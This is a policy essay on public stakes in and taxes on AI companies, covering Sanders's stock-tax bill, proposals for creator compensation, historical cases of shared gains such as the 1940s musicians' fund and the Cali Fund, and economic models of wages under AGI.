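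Compensation for theft and a share in a common resource are separate claims. If a company steals a novelist's books, paying her neighbour does not settle what it owes her. If human knowledge is a common resource, her neighbour has as good a claim as she does. The bill's findings mention the theft, but it would pay out only on the second ground, so a novelist with ten books in the training data would get no more than someone who had never published anything.

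The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, objects that the fund would not compensate people whose works the companies used illegally, and recommends lawsuits instead. Lawsuits have worked for some authors, but someone who spent ten years answering questions on a forum has almost no chance of winning damages.

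A developer would miss millions of posts but not hers alone, as in the earlier bargaining example. Equal public ownership would help people like her by letting them claim part of what they contributed together, without having to prove what each contributed.

The Volokh Conspiracy's other objection is that the argument would justify taking almost anything, since houses, phones, refrigerators and books all depend on knowledge that other people built up. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would reply that AI models are worthless without the public's data. AI developers also copied millions of works by living people, whereas a refrigerator maker learns from earlier engineers without needing to do that. These are reasonable answers for companies that train models, but not for companies that only make chips or run data centres, which depend on other people's knowledge much as a refrigerator maker does. Since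 most of the $7 trillion seems to come from outside the AI developers, the argument covers only a small part of the fund.

The argument also doesn't justify a public share of 50%. The models needed engineers, chips and investors willing to lose money, and since nobody can measure the public's contribution, the same argument could support a share of 5%. If the knowledge belongs to humanity, it is also odd to pay only Americans. The same $350 billion shared among about 8.2 billion people would come to $43 each.

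The argument supports both a public stake in AI developers and payment to creators, as long as the law treats them as separate debts. The fund could pay both the public and creators by reserving part of its payout for creators. Reserving 1% would give creators $3.5 billion a year, nearly ten times the total of published licence fees.

Sanders's reasoning counts against the special-case reading, which predicts that campaigners for wider sharing will rarely mention authors. It only partly supports the precedent reading, because Sanders borrowed the creators' argument but modeled his fund on those of oil states and did not use collecting societies or levies.

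### Would a tax paid in shares be constitutional?

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that half of a company's stock is clearly property, and that calling the seizure a tax makes no difference, because the government could otherwise take a house and call that a tax too. It cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking even though the building's owner lost only a small part of the roof to a cable box.

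Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a government need not collect taxes in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells because shells were "ordinary articles of commerce". Bearer-Friend and Polcz think company shares are also ordinary articles of commerce.

The oyster case is good support for payment in kind, but Maryland's tax, which was paid in shells, gave the state no say in how anyone ran an oyster business. Sanders, by contrast, wants the government to be able to block companies' decisions. A smaller tax, paid in non-voting shares, would probably be easier to defend. The public would still receive dividends, but not the control that Sanders wants.

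The Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for members of Congress, is much more cautious than either side. Its August 2026 report, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, notes in one sentence that companies subject to the transfer, or their shareholders, "may challenge its constitutionality". The report does not name a clause of the Constitution or predict who would win.

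### Trump's partnership and OpenAI's 5%

Some AI companies had already proposed public ownership. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay them the returns directly. Anthropic had proposed national funds with stakes in AI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wanted the federal government to send everyone cheques for a "universal HIGH INCOME", without committing his companies to pay for them. Sanders cites all three as support, but OpenAI at least had a much smaller stake in mind. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders and agreed with him in principle, though not on 50%.

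According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), President Trump told reporters in June that a public stake would be like a partnership with the American people, and "a beautiful thing". Axios also mentions stakes of 1% to 5%. In July Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had floated a 5% stake, days after Washington delayed its GPT-5.6 model. Altman had first pitched a government stake in early 2025, so the delay cannot fully explain the offer, but it gave the company another reason to make one.

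Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out", although Trump said he had discussed partnerships with both companies. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the government, which forced it to take its Fable model offline for a time. Anthropic seems to think public funds should own part of the AI industry, but it has not publicly offered the government its own shares. The fund it announced in October would remain under its control.

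Trump's officials disagreed about where the shares should go. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put them in "Trump Accounts", savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a public wealth fund. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold donated shares, or would have to put them in a government-linked body. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details by July. By early December 2026, neither the White House nor any AI company had announced a finished deal.

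The government has nevertheless bought into many other companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion. The government got 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares, and it got a special share in U.S. Steel, with veto powers, as a condition for approving the company's sale. Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences. In each case the government had money or a permission that the company wanted. This fits the same-forces reading well, because the state got its share much as a newspaper with a paywall does, by controlling something a company wanted.

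The public may not benefit from a share that the government owns. A July article in Fortune (2026) points out that the income from the government's existing stakes returns to the government without any specific purpose. Ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because the government would have a financial reason to help a company grow while having to decide whether the company's next model is safe to release. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is worth $60 billion.

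Bearer-Friend and Polcz call voluntary share offers corruption, saying AI companies use them to bribe Trump to stall regulation. They expect secret deals for non-voting shares, which a later administration could undo. No deal that would confirm this has become public, but the companies would have little reason to offer shares if they expected nothing in return.

### Taxing profits, use or computing

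A government that doesn't want to own shares can collect cash taxes on AI companies' profits, the use of their models, or the computers the models run on.

The earlier example of a writing assistant helps compare these. The company takes in $100 million, has costs of $60 million and needs $10 million of profit to keep its investors. A weaker rival has the same costs and needs the same profit, but takes in only $72 million.

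| | Successful company | Weaker rival |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $72 million |
| Profit before tax | $40 million | $12 million |
| Profit after a 25% tax on profit | $30 million | $9 million |
| Profit after a 10% tax on revenue | $30 million | $4.8 million |

Both taxes collect $10 million from the successful company. Unless the rival can raise its prices, the profits tax leaves it $1 million short of what its investors need, and the revenue tax leaves it $5.2 million short. A profits tax that exempted the $10 million that investors need would fall only on rent and would leave the rival in business.

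This is the main argument for taxing profits, and the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, makes a similar one. But a profits tax would collect nothing from companies that are still losing money, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A profitable company can lower its tax bill by moving its patents or models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paying that subsidiary to use them. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a more left-leaning group, would tighten the rules on tax havens. It also wants to tax gains on shares as they build up or when owners leave the shares to their heirs, which would reach founders whose wealth is almost entirely in shares they never sell.

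In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a tax on AI use. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes it as a tax on the tokens that models process, with a rate that depends on the unemployment rate. The tax would collect more as unemployment rose, and loss-making companies could owe it too. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as childcare, health care and construction. A displaced translator might get one of these jobs, though it would not use her skills.

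The token is an awkward unit to tax, because developers decide how to divide text into tokens and could make each one longer. A flat charge would also fall much more heavily on cheap services. If the tax were 50 cents per million tokens, a service that charged 50 cents for that many would have to double its price to cover the tax, while one that charged $25 would need to raise its price by only 2%. Users could avoid the tax by running a freely available model on their own machines. Casar's bill concentrates on uses of AI that lead to job cuts, but an employer that stops hiring instead would be hard to detect.

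Taxes on computing are easier to collect because large data centres are hard to hide. Andrea Salinas, a Democratic representative from Oregon, would charge data centres one cent for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. She expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year, or about $5 per American. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, drafted a tax on data-centre operators' revenue and wants the money to help people whom AI harms. But a company can avoid such taxes by building its next data centre in Canada and serving American customers from there. A tax on sales to American customers would prevent this, as Open Future's scheme would in Europe.

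Sanders's tax is harder to avoid by shifting profits, because it takes a share of the whole company. His bill would still treat a company that moved its headquarters abroad as American if it kept most of its shareholders, or if it kept its managers and much of its business in the United States. But a new company could start abroad. Phillip Magness, an economist quoted in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), warns that the tax could push a highly mobile industry offshore.

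Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expect any special tax on AI to slow its use without raising enough to make much difference to the national debt. They would rather tax income from capital more heavily in general. The Bipartisan Policy Center also considers broader reforms simpler and more durable, according to Leddy's *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*. At present an employer owes payroll tax on wages but not on the software that replaces a worker. Congress could correct this without having to define an AI company, which takes several pages of Sanders's bill. However, the money would probably go into the general budget, where creators and displaced workers would have to compete with everyone else for it.

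### Why two supporters have not produced a law

Sanders and Trump both want the public to own part of the AI companies, but they agree on little else. Sanders wants a compulsory 50% stake with voting rights, partly so that the public can slow AI down. Trump wants voluntary stakes, which would become more valuable as the companies grow. In their recommendations to Congress, the White House and its allies have also treated AI rules as a threat to American competitiveness with China.

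The Senate sent Sanders's bill to its Finance Committee the day he introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026), and it was still in committee in August. Republicans controlled Congress, and Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC told Leddy that he was "not hearing anything" from them about taxing AI. On 31 August Trump wrote that towns that rejected data centres would end up "backwards and poor", and Kumar expected this to make Republicans even more careful. A few Republicans are more open to higher corporate taxes, including Josh Hawley, who had also introduced the bill requiring creators' consent.

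The bill has critics on both sides of politics. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Sanders wants political control of the companies, but he also blames the stakes the government has taken in companies under Trump, which he says "opened the door" to it. A blogger at the Volokh Conspiracy asks Sanders's supporters whether they want Trump to have that power. If Congress had passed the bill in June, Trump would have nominated the first commissioners from lists drawn up by Republican leaders. *Why We Don't Need (Or Want) Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fun* (2026), in National Memo, opposes the fund, although its author is a "big fan" of Sanders.

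Polls are only a rough guide to how voters would see a public stake. In late 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University asked 3,297 American adults whether they supported a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI, and 48% did. Support was 65% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans. About 80% of supporters thought companies that benefit from AI should pay higher taxes to fund it, but fewer than half would pay higher taxes themselves. The question did not mention government ownership, and most people at the time had never used a chatbot. Axios reports that AI is now broadly unpopular in the United States and that some industry leaders hope a public stake would improve its image. People who dislike AI might welcome a share of the profits, or they might prefer Sanders's other bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

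Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill in January. The stock tax would also have to be reintroduced, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. Sanders is set to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on job losses. But tax bills go to the Finance Committee, whose senior Democrat has drafted a tax on data centres instead. Trump could veto either tax, and Democrats would then need two thirds of both chambers to override him.

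## How did earlier disputes over shared gains end?

No country has yet legally required AI companies to hand over shares or pay creators, so there are no results to study. But other groups have demanded part of a gain they contributed to or suffered from. They include American musicians in the 1940s, newspapers whose articles appear on Google and Facebook, countries whose plants and microbes supplied genetic data, and American workers who lost their jobs to imports.

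### The musicians who stopped recording

Sound films put roughly 20,000 American theatre musicians out of work around 1930. Radio stations and jukeboxes then began to replace live bands with records. A trumpeter earned one fee for a recording session, and bars that used to hire trumpeters could play the record for years.

On 1 August 1942, the American Federation of Musicians barred all its members from making records. It had about 136,000 members, according to Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike* (2022). In February 1943 its president, James Petrillo, offered to end the ban if record companies paid the union a fixed royalty, which it would distribute to unemployed musicians. Local 802 AFM's *The silence was deafening*, a history by the union's New York branch, calls the request novel because it asked employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by new technology. The companies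 refused to pay into a fund that the union alone would control.

The record companies could wait at first. They had recorded heavily before the deadline, and they reissued old records such as Frank Sinatra's "All or Nothing at All", which had sold poorly in 1939 and became a hit in 1943. Singers did not have to belong to the union, so some recorded with choirs instead of orchestras. AI companies, which hold copies of millions of existing books, could also last a long time without new ones. The record companies' stock, however, lost its value within a year or two because fashions in popular music change quickly.

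Decca, which depended on current hits, signed in September 1943. The other two large companies, Victor and Columbia, belonged to broadcasting groups and held out, while Decca recorded new songs without competition from them. Petrillo meanwhile refused to end the ban, despite a government order and a personal request from President Roosevelt. Victor and Columbia gave in on 11 November 1944. More than 600 labels eventually agreed to pay.

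An article on worldhistory.us explains why the musicians stayed united. Only the top players earned much from records, so most members lost little by refusing to make them, and they could still play live. The companies also had no substitute for them. The article contrasts this with 1941, when ASCAP, a collecting society for songwriters, failed to get more money from radio networks. The networks played songs from a rival society and old tunes that were out of copyright until ASCAP gave in. The two disputes were only a year apart, in the same industry, and the outcome depended on whether the buyers had a substitute.

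The royalty was a quarter of a cent on the cheapest records and about 1% of the retail price on most others. In late 1944 Petrillo expected it to raise $4 million a year, according to the trade paper Motion Picture Herald (1944), although the companies that had already signed had paid only $115,000. Americans spent about $224 million on records in 1947. One percent of that is $2.2 million, or about $16 for each union member, which would not have replaced anyone's job. The union used the money to put on free public concerts, which gave the musicians it hired a night's work at the normal rate.

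Congress objected to the union's control of the money, as the companies had. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a law restricting unions, prohibited employers from paying into funds that a union ran by itself. Petrillo's second ban began on 1 January 1948 and lasted until December, when the companies agreed to pay the same kind of royalty to an independent trustee. According to Jacobin, the trustee's fund was the country's largest employer of musicians for decades. It still exists, but it shrank as record sales fell.

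The musicians' success also encouraged others, which supports the precedent reading. The Motion Picture Herald reported that Hollywood unions were asking for similar payments, with the stagehands' union wanting 5% of its members' studio payroll. Within two years the idea had spread from entertainment to heavy industry, helped by the fact that miners could also stop work. In 1946 coal miners won a royalty of 5 cents on every ton to pay for pensions and medical care. The precedent also provoked opposition, and the miners' fund was one of the reasons for the restrictions in the Taft-Hartley Act.

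The fund's worst later trouble came from inside the union. By the 1950s a few thousand studio players in Los Angeles were making many of the recordings, while the fund paid for concerts across the United States and Canada. When Petrillo also diverted a pay rise into the fund, some of the studio players rebelled, and in 1958 they set up a rival union. In 1964 the record companies began paying part of the money directly to the musicians who had made the recordings. A scheme that diverted AI companies' payments from specialists to support everyone else could cause the same resentment.

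### Making platforms pay for news

Newspapers lost most of their advertising to Google and Facebook in the 2000s and 2010s. Publishers argued that the platforms also profited from showing their headlines and articles. The platforms replied that they sent publishers readers for free.

Australia's parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code in February 2021. The code allowed the government to designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with news businesses. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. Just before the vote, Facebook removed news from its Australian service. It brought the news back about a week later, when the government agreed to consider a platform's voluntary deals before designating it. The government never designated a platform, but Google and Facebook signed deals worth more than A$200 million a year, about US$140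 million. In 2020 the chairman of Nine, a large publisher, had asked for A$600 million, which he estimated was 10% of the two companies' Australian advertising revenue. By his figures, the publishers got a little over 3% of that revenue.

The platforms also decided whom to pay. Facebook turned down the public broadcaster SBS and The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. In March 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its deals, which had brought publishers about A$70 million a year. The government could have designated Meta, but Meta could have responded by blocking news again.

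In June 2023, Canada's parliament passed the Online News Act, which required the largest platforms that made news available to bargain with news outlets. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August. In the first weeks, Canadians used Facebook about as much as before. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research project, estimated that the outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two services. The ban was a fairly clean test of whether Meta needed news, as publishers had believed, and the early usage figures suggest it did not.

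Google also threatened to remove news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The government's draft rules would have required about C$172 million, or 4% of Google's Canadian revenue by the government's formula, so the deal cut the rate to about 2.3%. Google pays the whole sum to one organisation, which divides most of it according to how many journalists each outlet employs. The government had also expected about C$62 million from Meta. Google probably paid while Meta dropped news because many people use a search engine to look for news, whereas most Facebook users can do without it.

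Under Australia's second law, Meta can no longer avoid paying by removing news. In August 2026 parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge of 2.5% of local advertising revenue on Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn. According to Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, the charge applies whether or not a platform carries news, but a platform can avoid it by making deals with eight news businesses. A platform with A$1 billion of Australian advertising revenue and no such deals would owe A$25 million even if it blocked every newspaper. To avoid both the charge and the deals, it would have to stop selling advertising in Australia.

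*The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* (Gray, 2026) reports that the White House had called an earlier version of the law "foreign extortion". That draft set the rate at 2.25%, and the government raised the rate after the White House complained. This is the best evidence so far that a medium-sized country can charge American technology companies over Washington's objections, though the law is too new to have raised much money and the US could still retaliate with tariffs.

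The big publishers influenced how the money will be shared. The government had planned to limit any one outlet to 17% of a platform's payment, down from 25%. Nine and News Corp protested that this undervalued the companies that employ the most journalists, and the government restored the 25% limit the day before it introduced the bill (AdNews, *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'*, 2026). Smaller publishers also benefited, through a larger weighting for regional journalists and small publishers, and grants for outlets with revenue under A$150,000 (AdNews, *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament*, 2026).

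The news levy does not cover AI companies. Australian ministers were considering how AI companies should pay for training data that same summer, but they kept the two questions separate, even though they had a working model of a levy. If the news levy is a precedent for AI, we would expect it to extend to chatbots eventually, since they also answer questions with newspapers' reporting, but it had not done so by the time the bill passed.

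### The Cali Fund's first $7,085

The closest parallel to training data is genetic sequence data, the digital record of an organism's DNA. Companies use genetic sequences to develop drugs, cosmetics and crops, and scientists have put huge numbers of them in public databases. A company that collects a plant in Brazil may need the country's consent and have to share the profits, but it can download the plant's genetic sequence for free. As with text on the open web, any number of companies can use the same sequence, and it is hard to work out how much one sequence contributed to a product.

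In November 2024 the countries that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, agreed to create the Cali Fund. Their decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), asks larger companies that benefit from genetic sequence data to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The two rates give the same sum when profit is 10% of revenue. A cosmetics company with $500 million in revenue and $20 million in profit would contribute $200,000 at the profit rate or $500,000 at the revenue rate.

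At least half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities, who look after much of the world's wildlife. The listed industries include pharmaceuticals, plant breeding and services that apply AI to genetic data. However, the decision uses "should" throughout and only invites governments to encourage companies to pay.

The designers of the UN biodiversity fund mentioned $1 billion a year as a possibility. Economists who modelled it company by company estimated that it would raise $3.6 billion a year if all 21,690 eligible firms paid, and $929 million with more realistic voluntary participation. By 20 October 2026, about 20 months after its launch, the fund had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

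The money came from three small companies. TierraViva AI, a British start-up, paid the first $1,000 in November 2025. Its chief executive called the payment an "ice-breaker" in Chandrasekhar and Dwyer's *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025). TierraViva is too small to meet the thresholds, so it was not among the companies that the countries had asked to pay. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company that was the first to pledge, had paid nothing by that December. According to the Cali Fund Interim Secretariat's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026), borrowed staff had to run the fund in 2025 because there was no money for a permanent office.

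Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told The Straits Times that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. Paying got Decca its musicians back while its rivals had none, but a drug company that pays the Cali Fund gets the same sequences as one that doesn't. The fund issues certificates showing that a company has shared its benefits for the year, but companies worry that individual countries will not accept them and will charge again.

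The drug industry also opposes the fund's design. Its international federation told The Straits Times that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies use data to discover medicines. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, found documents in which the federation called for a "radical rethink" of the mechanism's rationale. The objection has some force because a company owes the same percentage whether genetic data was essential to its products or barely mattered. But measuring one sequence's contribution may be as impossible as measuring one novel's contribution to a language model. If so, the fund would collect nothing if it required a good measurement before charging companies.

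Governments met again in October 2026, in Armenia. The president's draft of a new decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the voluntary rates and referred the unsettled questions to a working group that would report to the next summit, in 2028. Under the draft, the fund could start paying out before then only if it held $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the present pace. No country yet has a law that rewards companies for contributing, and one campaigner told The Straits Times that none is discussing one.

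This is a warning for voluntary schemes in AI, particularly Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises, although those companies at least chose to make theirs. It applies less to Open Future's levy, which would be compulsory for anyone who sells access to a model in Europe.

### Helping workers who lost their jobs to imports

Economists generally think that trade makes a country richer overall but leaves some people worse off. The winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The United States tried to compensate the losers for 60 years through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which makes the program a useful test of whether this compensation happens in practice.

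President Kennedy proposed the programme to win support for lower tariffs, and Congress created it in 1962. The rules were so strict that the government approved no petitions until late 1969, and Congress loosened them in 1974. A group of laid-off workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Department of Labor, which investigated whether imports, or in later years the employer's move abroad, had contributed to the layoffs. Workers whose petition succeeded could get retraining, extra weeks of unemployment pay while they trained, and help with moving. Those over 50 who took a worse-paid job could get half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years.

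The department approved roughly five million workers after 1975, but fewer than half of them used the programme. Many other workers never petitioned. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied places that competed with Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. For every $1,000 of extra imports per worker, wage income fell by about $550 a year per adult. Government benefits rose by about $58 per person, replacing only about a tenth of the loss. Only 23 cents of the $58 came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, while more than $8 came from disability pensions. Most of the help came from general programmes, where eligibility did not depend on why people had lost their jobs.

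Researchers disagree about how much the programme helped participants. An evaluation for the Department of Labor, published in 2012, compared participants with similar unemployed workers. Four years after losing their jobs, participants worked about as much but earned around $3,300 a year less, and the evaluators estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose petitions went to more and less lenient investigators at the department, since petitions were assigned almost at random. Workers who got a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Hyman's comparison is more convincing, because people who choose retraining may differ from those who don't in ways that evaluators cannot see.

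The programme probably helped the few people it reached. A similar scheme for AI would also require a laid-off translator to prove that she lost her job because of AI, and a graduate who had not yet found a job could not petition.

Workers displaced by imports could not withhold those imports, so their influence came from votes in Congress. Presidents repeatedly had to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for these workers, to get their trade agreements through, for example in 2002 and 2015. After 2021 no president was asking Congress for a big trade deal, so the programme's supporters had little to bargain with. It stopped accepting new workers on 1 July 2022, and an attempt to revive it that December failed.

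The workers' share of the gain is very hard to estimate. The programme cost about $750 million a year in the mid-2010s. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, which favours open trade, estimated that the US gained $2.1 trillion a year from the growth of trade since 1950, and the programme's budget was 0.04% of that. In models of trade with China alone, the US gain is about 0.2% of spending, or some $25 billion a year, and the budget would be 3% of that.

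### What the payers could avoid

| Case | Could the losers withhold anything? | Did payers have to pay? | Could payers leave? | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians' fund, from 1943 | Yes, all new recordings | Only if they wanted musicians | No, unless they gave up new records | About 1% of record sales |
| Australia's news code, 2021 | Very little | No, but the government could force them to bargain | Yes, and Meta did in 2024 | A little over 3% of advertising revenue at first |
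| Canada's news law, 2023 | Very little | Yes, if they carried news | Yes, and Meta did at once | About 2.3% of Google's Canadian revenue, nothing from Meta |
| Australia's news levy, 2026 | Very little | Yes, unless they made deals | Only by giving up Australian advertising | Up to 2.5% of local advertising revenue |
| Cali Fund, 2025 | No, the data was already public | No | They never had to join | Almost nothing |
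| Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 to 2022 | No, but they had votes | Yes, through taxes | No | Between 0.04% and 3% of estimated gains |

The same-forces reading fits these cases well. Only the musicians could withhold something buyers badly needed, and they won against the government's wishes. Groups with nothing to withhold were paid only if the law made someone pay. In Canada, the law worked on the company that had more to lose by leaving. Private copying levies fit the same pattern, because a seller cannot avoid France's levy on phones without giving up phone sales there.

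The cases suggest that a fair claim is not enough to secure a share of the gains. The countries behind the Cali Fund had formally agreed that users of genetic data should share the benefits, but almost no user did. Political support, however, can substitute for bargaining power for a long time. Workers hurt by imports had little leverage over anyone except members of Congress, yet their assistance programme lasted 60 years, far longer than Meta's deals with Australian publishers.

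The percentages in the last column are shares of different things: record sales, advertising revenue, and estimates of national income that differ by a factor of more than 80. They therefore don't establish 1% to 3% as the going rate for compensating people who lose from a new technology. A share of a company's revenue is also not the same as a share of its gain. If a platform keeps 30 cents of profit from each dollar of advertising, a 2.5% charge on revenue takes about 8% of its profit.

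The choice of cases matters even more. Alaska has typically charged a royalty of one-eighth on its oil, and including it would have quadrupled the top of the range. At the other end, Britain's handloom weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808, as their pay was collapsing, and Parliament refused. People who got nothing rarely leave a fund with accounts, so any list of earlier settlements probably makes compensation look more common than it has been.

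## How far does the comparison hold for much more capable AI?

In earlier disputes, musicians, publishers and workers hurt by imports claimed a share of one industry's income or one policy's gains. Most other people went on living on their wages. Transformative AI could change that for nearly everyone. Economists who study this usually imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can do, and ask who would earn the income.

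### How wages can collapse before AI can do everything

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat human work as a collection of small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Both people and machines can do the tasks below a certain line in this ranking, and only people can do the tasks above it. The line moves up as AI improves.

In their simulation, the economy starts with machines that can do 4.6 times as much work as its people, so people supply about 18% (1/5.6) of the total. As long as more than 18% of tasks need a person, employers compete for workers and wages stay above what a machine earns. When fewer do, some people have to take work that machines also do. Workers in the model are interchangeable, so everyone's wage then falls to what a machine earns, even for those doing tasks that no machine can do.

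Building more machines postpones the fall. If machines could do nine times as much work as people, people would supply 10% of the work, and wages would hold up until machines could do 90% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, and Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

| How fast AI takes over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They grow along with output, at about 2% a year |
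| All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Many tasks at once, then slowly | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, is more optimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) but just as pessimistic about the labour share. He points out that computing power would still be scarce after AGI. A person who does a job frees computing power for other uses, and her wage can rise as high as the cost of the computing that would replace her. If replacing a translator takes $30 of computing an hour, she can't earn more than $30 an hour.

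Suppose everyone's work together is worth as much as 10 units of computing, and the economy also has 10 units of computing. Wages are then half of all income. If the economy later has 990 units of computing, wages are 1% of income, although nobody's pay has fallen.

Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of the world's computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would catch up in 16 to 23 years, provided that AI used that power as efficiently as a brain does.

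He also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce now, so a competitive economy cannot pay them less than that. As he acknowledges, this fails if the workers need something scarce that AI companies also want. A farmer in the AI-free zone, for example, would still have to outbid a data centre for her field. Korinek and Suh include such a resource in one simulation, with a 10% share of income. Wages then peak after about ten years and after 25 fall to what it would cost to have a machine do the same work, even though AI takes over tasks slowly. Restrepo expects AI to help produce more energy and usable land, which would soften the effect.

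Governments could reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation enough to keep wages growing sacrifices little output at first, but eventually almost all the output the economy could have had.

### Would the labour share fall to zero?

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that much more capable AI would raise the share of income going to the owners of capital. Until now, adding machines has raised wages, because extra machines are of little use without people to work them. If robots can do that work, owners can keep adding machines without lowering the return on them much, and their share of income keeps rising. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half keep about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap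 house in Kansas City doesn't help produce computers or robots. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep tax on large fortunes, coordinated worldwide, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the labour share could fall a long way but would reach zero only in a very special case. Either people would need to have no comparative advantage over machines in any task, or capital would have to keep accumulating forever. Investors keep building machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI chips lose 30% of their value a year because better ones replace them, and savers want a 3% return, each new chip must earn 33% of its price a year, however many already exist. If the return ever drops below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving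 70% or 80% of income.

In Korinek and Suh's model, much depends on this return. They assume that a machine earns 50% a year when people no longer hold it back, and that investors need 14%. Long-run growth is half the gap, or 18% a year. With Albrecht's 33%, growth would fall to 8.5%, but accumulation would continue. It would stop if the machine earned only 30%. Nobody knows the true figure for an economy that does not exist yet. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that the key assumptions in these debates often go unstated.

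Albrecht also objects to taxing capital while wages still matter. If savers insist on 3% after tax, a 25% tax means machines must earn 4% before tax. Investors then build fewer machines, workers have less equipment, and wages fall. This is a good argument against an ordinary tax on investment, but a much weaker one against a tax on rent, which leaves investors with the return they need.

For most households, a labour share of income of 25% would be almost as alarming as zero, since wages now make up over half of American income. The political difference is larger, because at 25% workers could still strike and governments could still tax their pay.

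### Who would earn the rents?

Computer chips are scarce only until factories make more. Korinek and Suh therefore expect computing to earn very high returns for a while, possibly a long while, and then about the same as any other equipment. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) adds that even if the stock of computing were fixed, its owners would collect a rent only while users wanted more work done than the machines could process.

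Land stays scarce, AI needs it for data centres and factories, and owners can't move it abroad. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) therefore considers land a good thing to tax, and applies similar reasoning to energy. These taxes may raise only modest sums, though. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources generate about 5% of world income. Taxing all the income from natural resources today would raise roughly $6 trillion a year, or about $730 per person.

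Cheap AI would not necessarily push land rents up either. Suppose a household spends $1,000 a year on software and the price halves. If it buys the same amount as before, it has $500 more to bid for a house in a good area. If it buys three times as much, it spends $1,500 and has $500 less for housing. So rents in good areas depend on people's total spending on the cheaper goods, which can't be predicted from the price alone.

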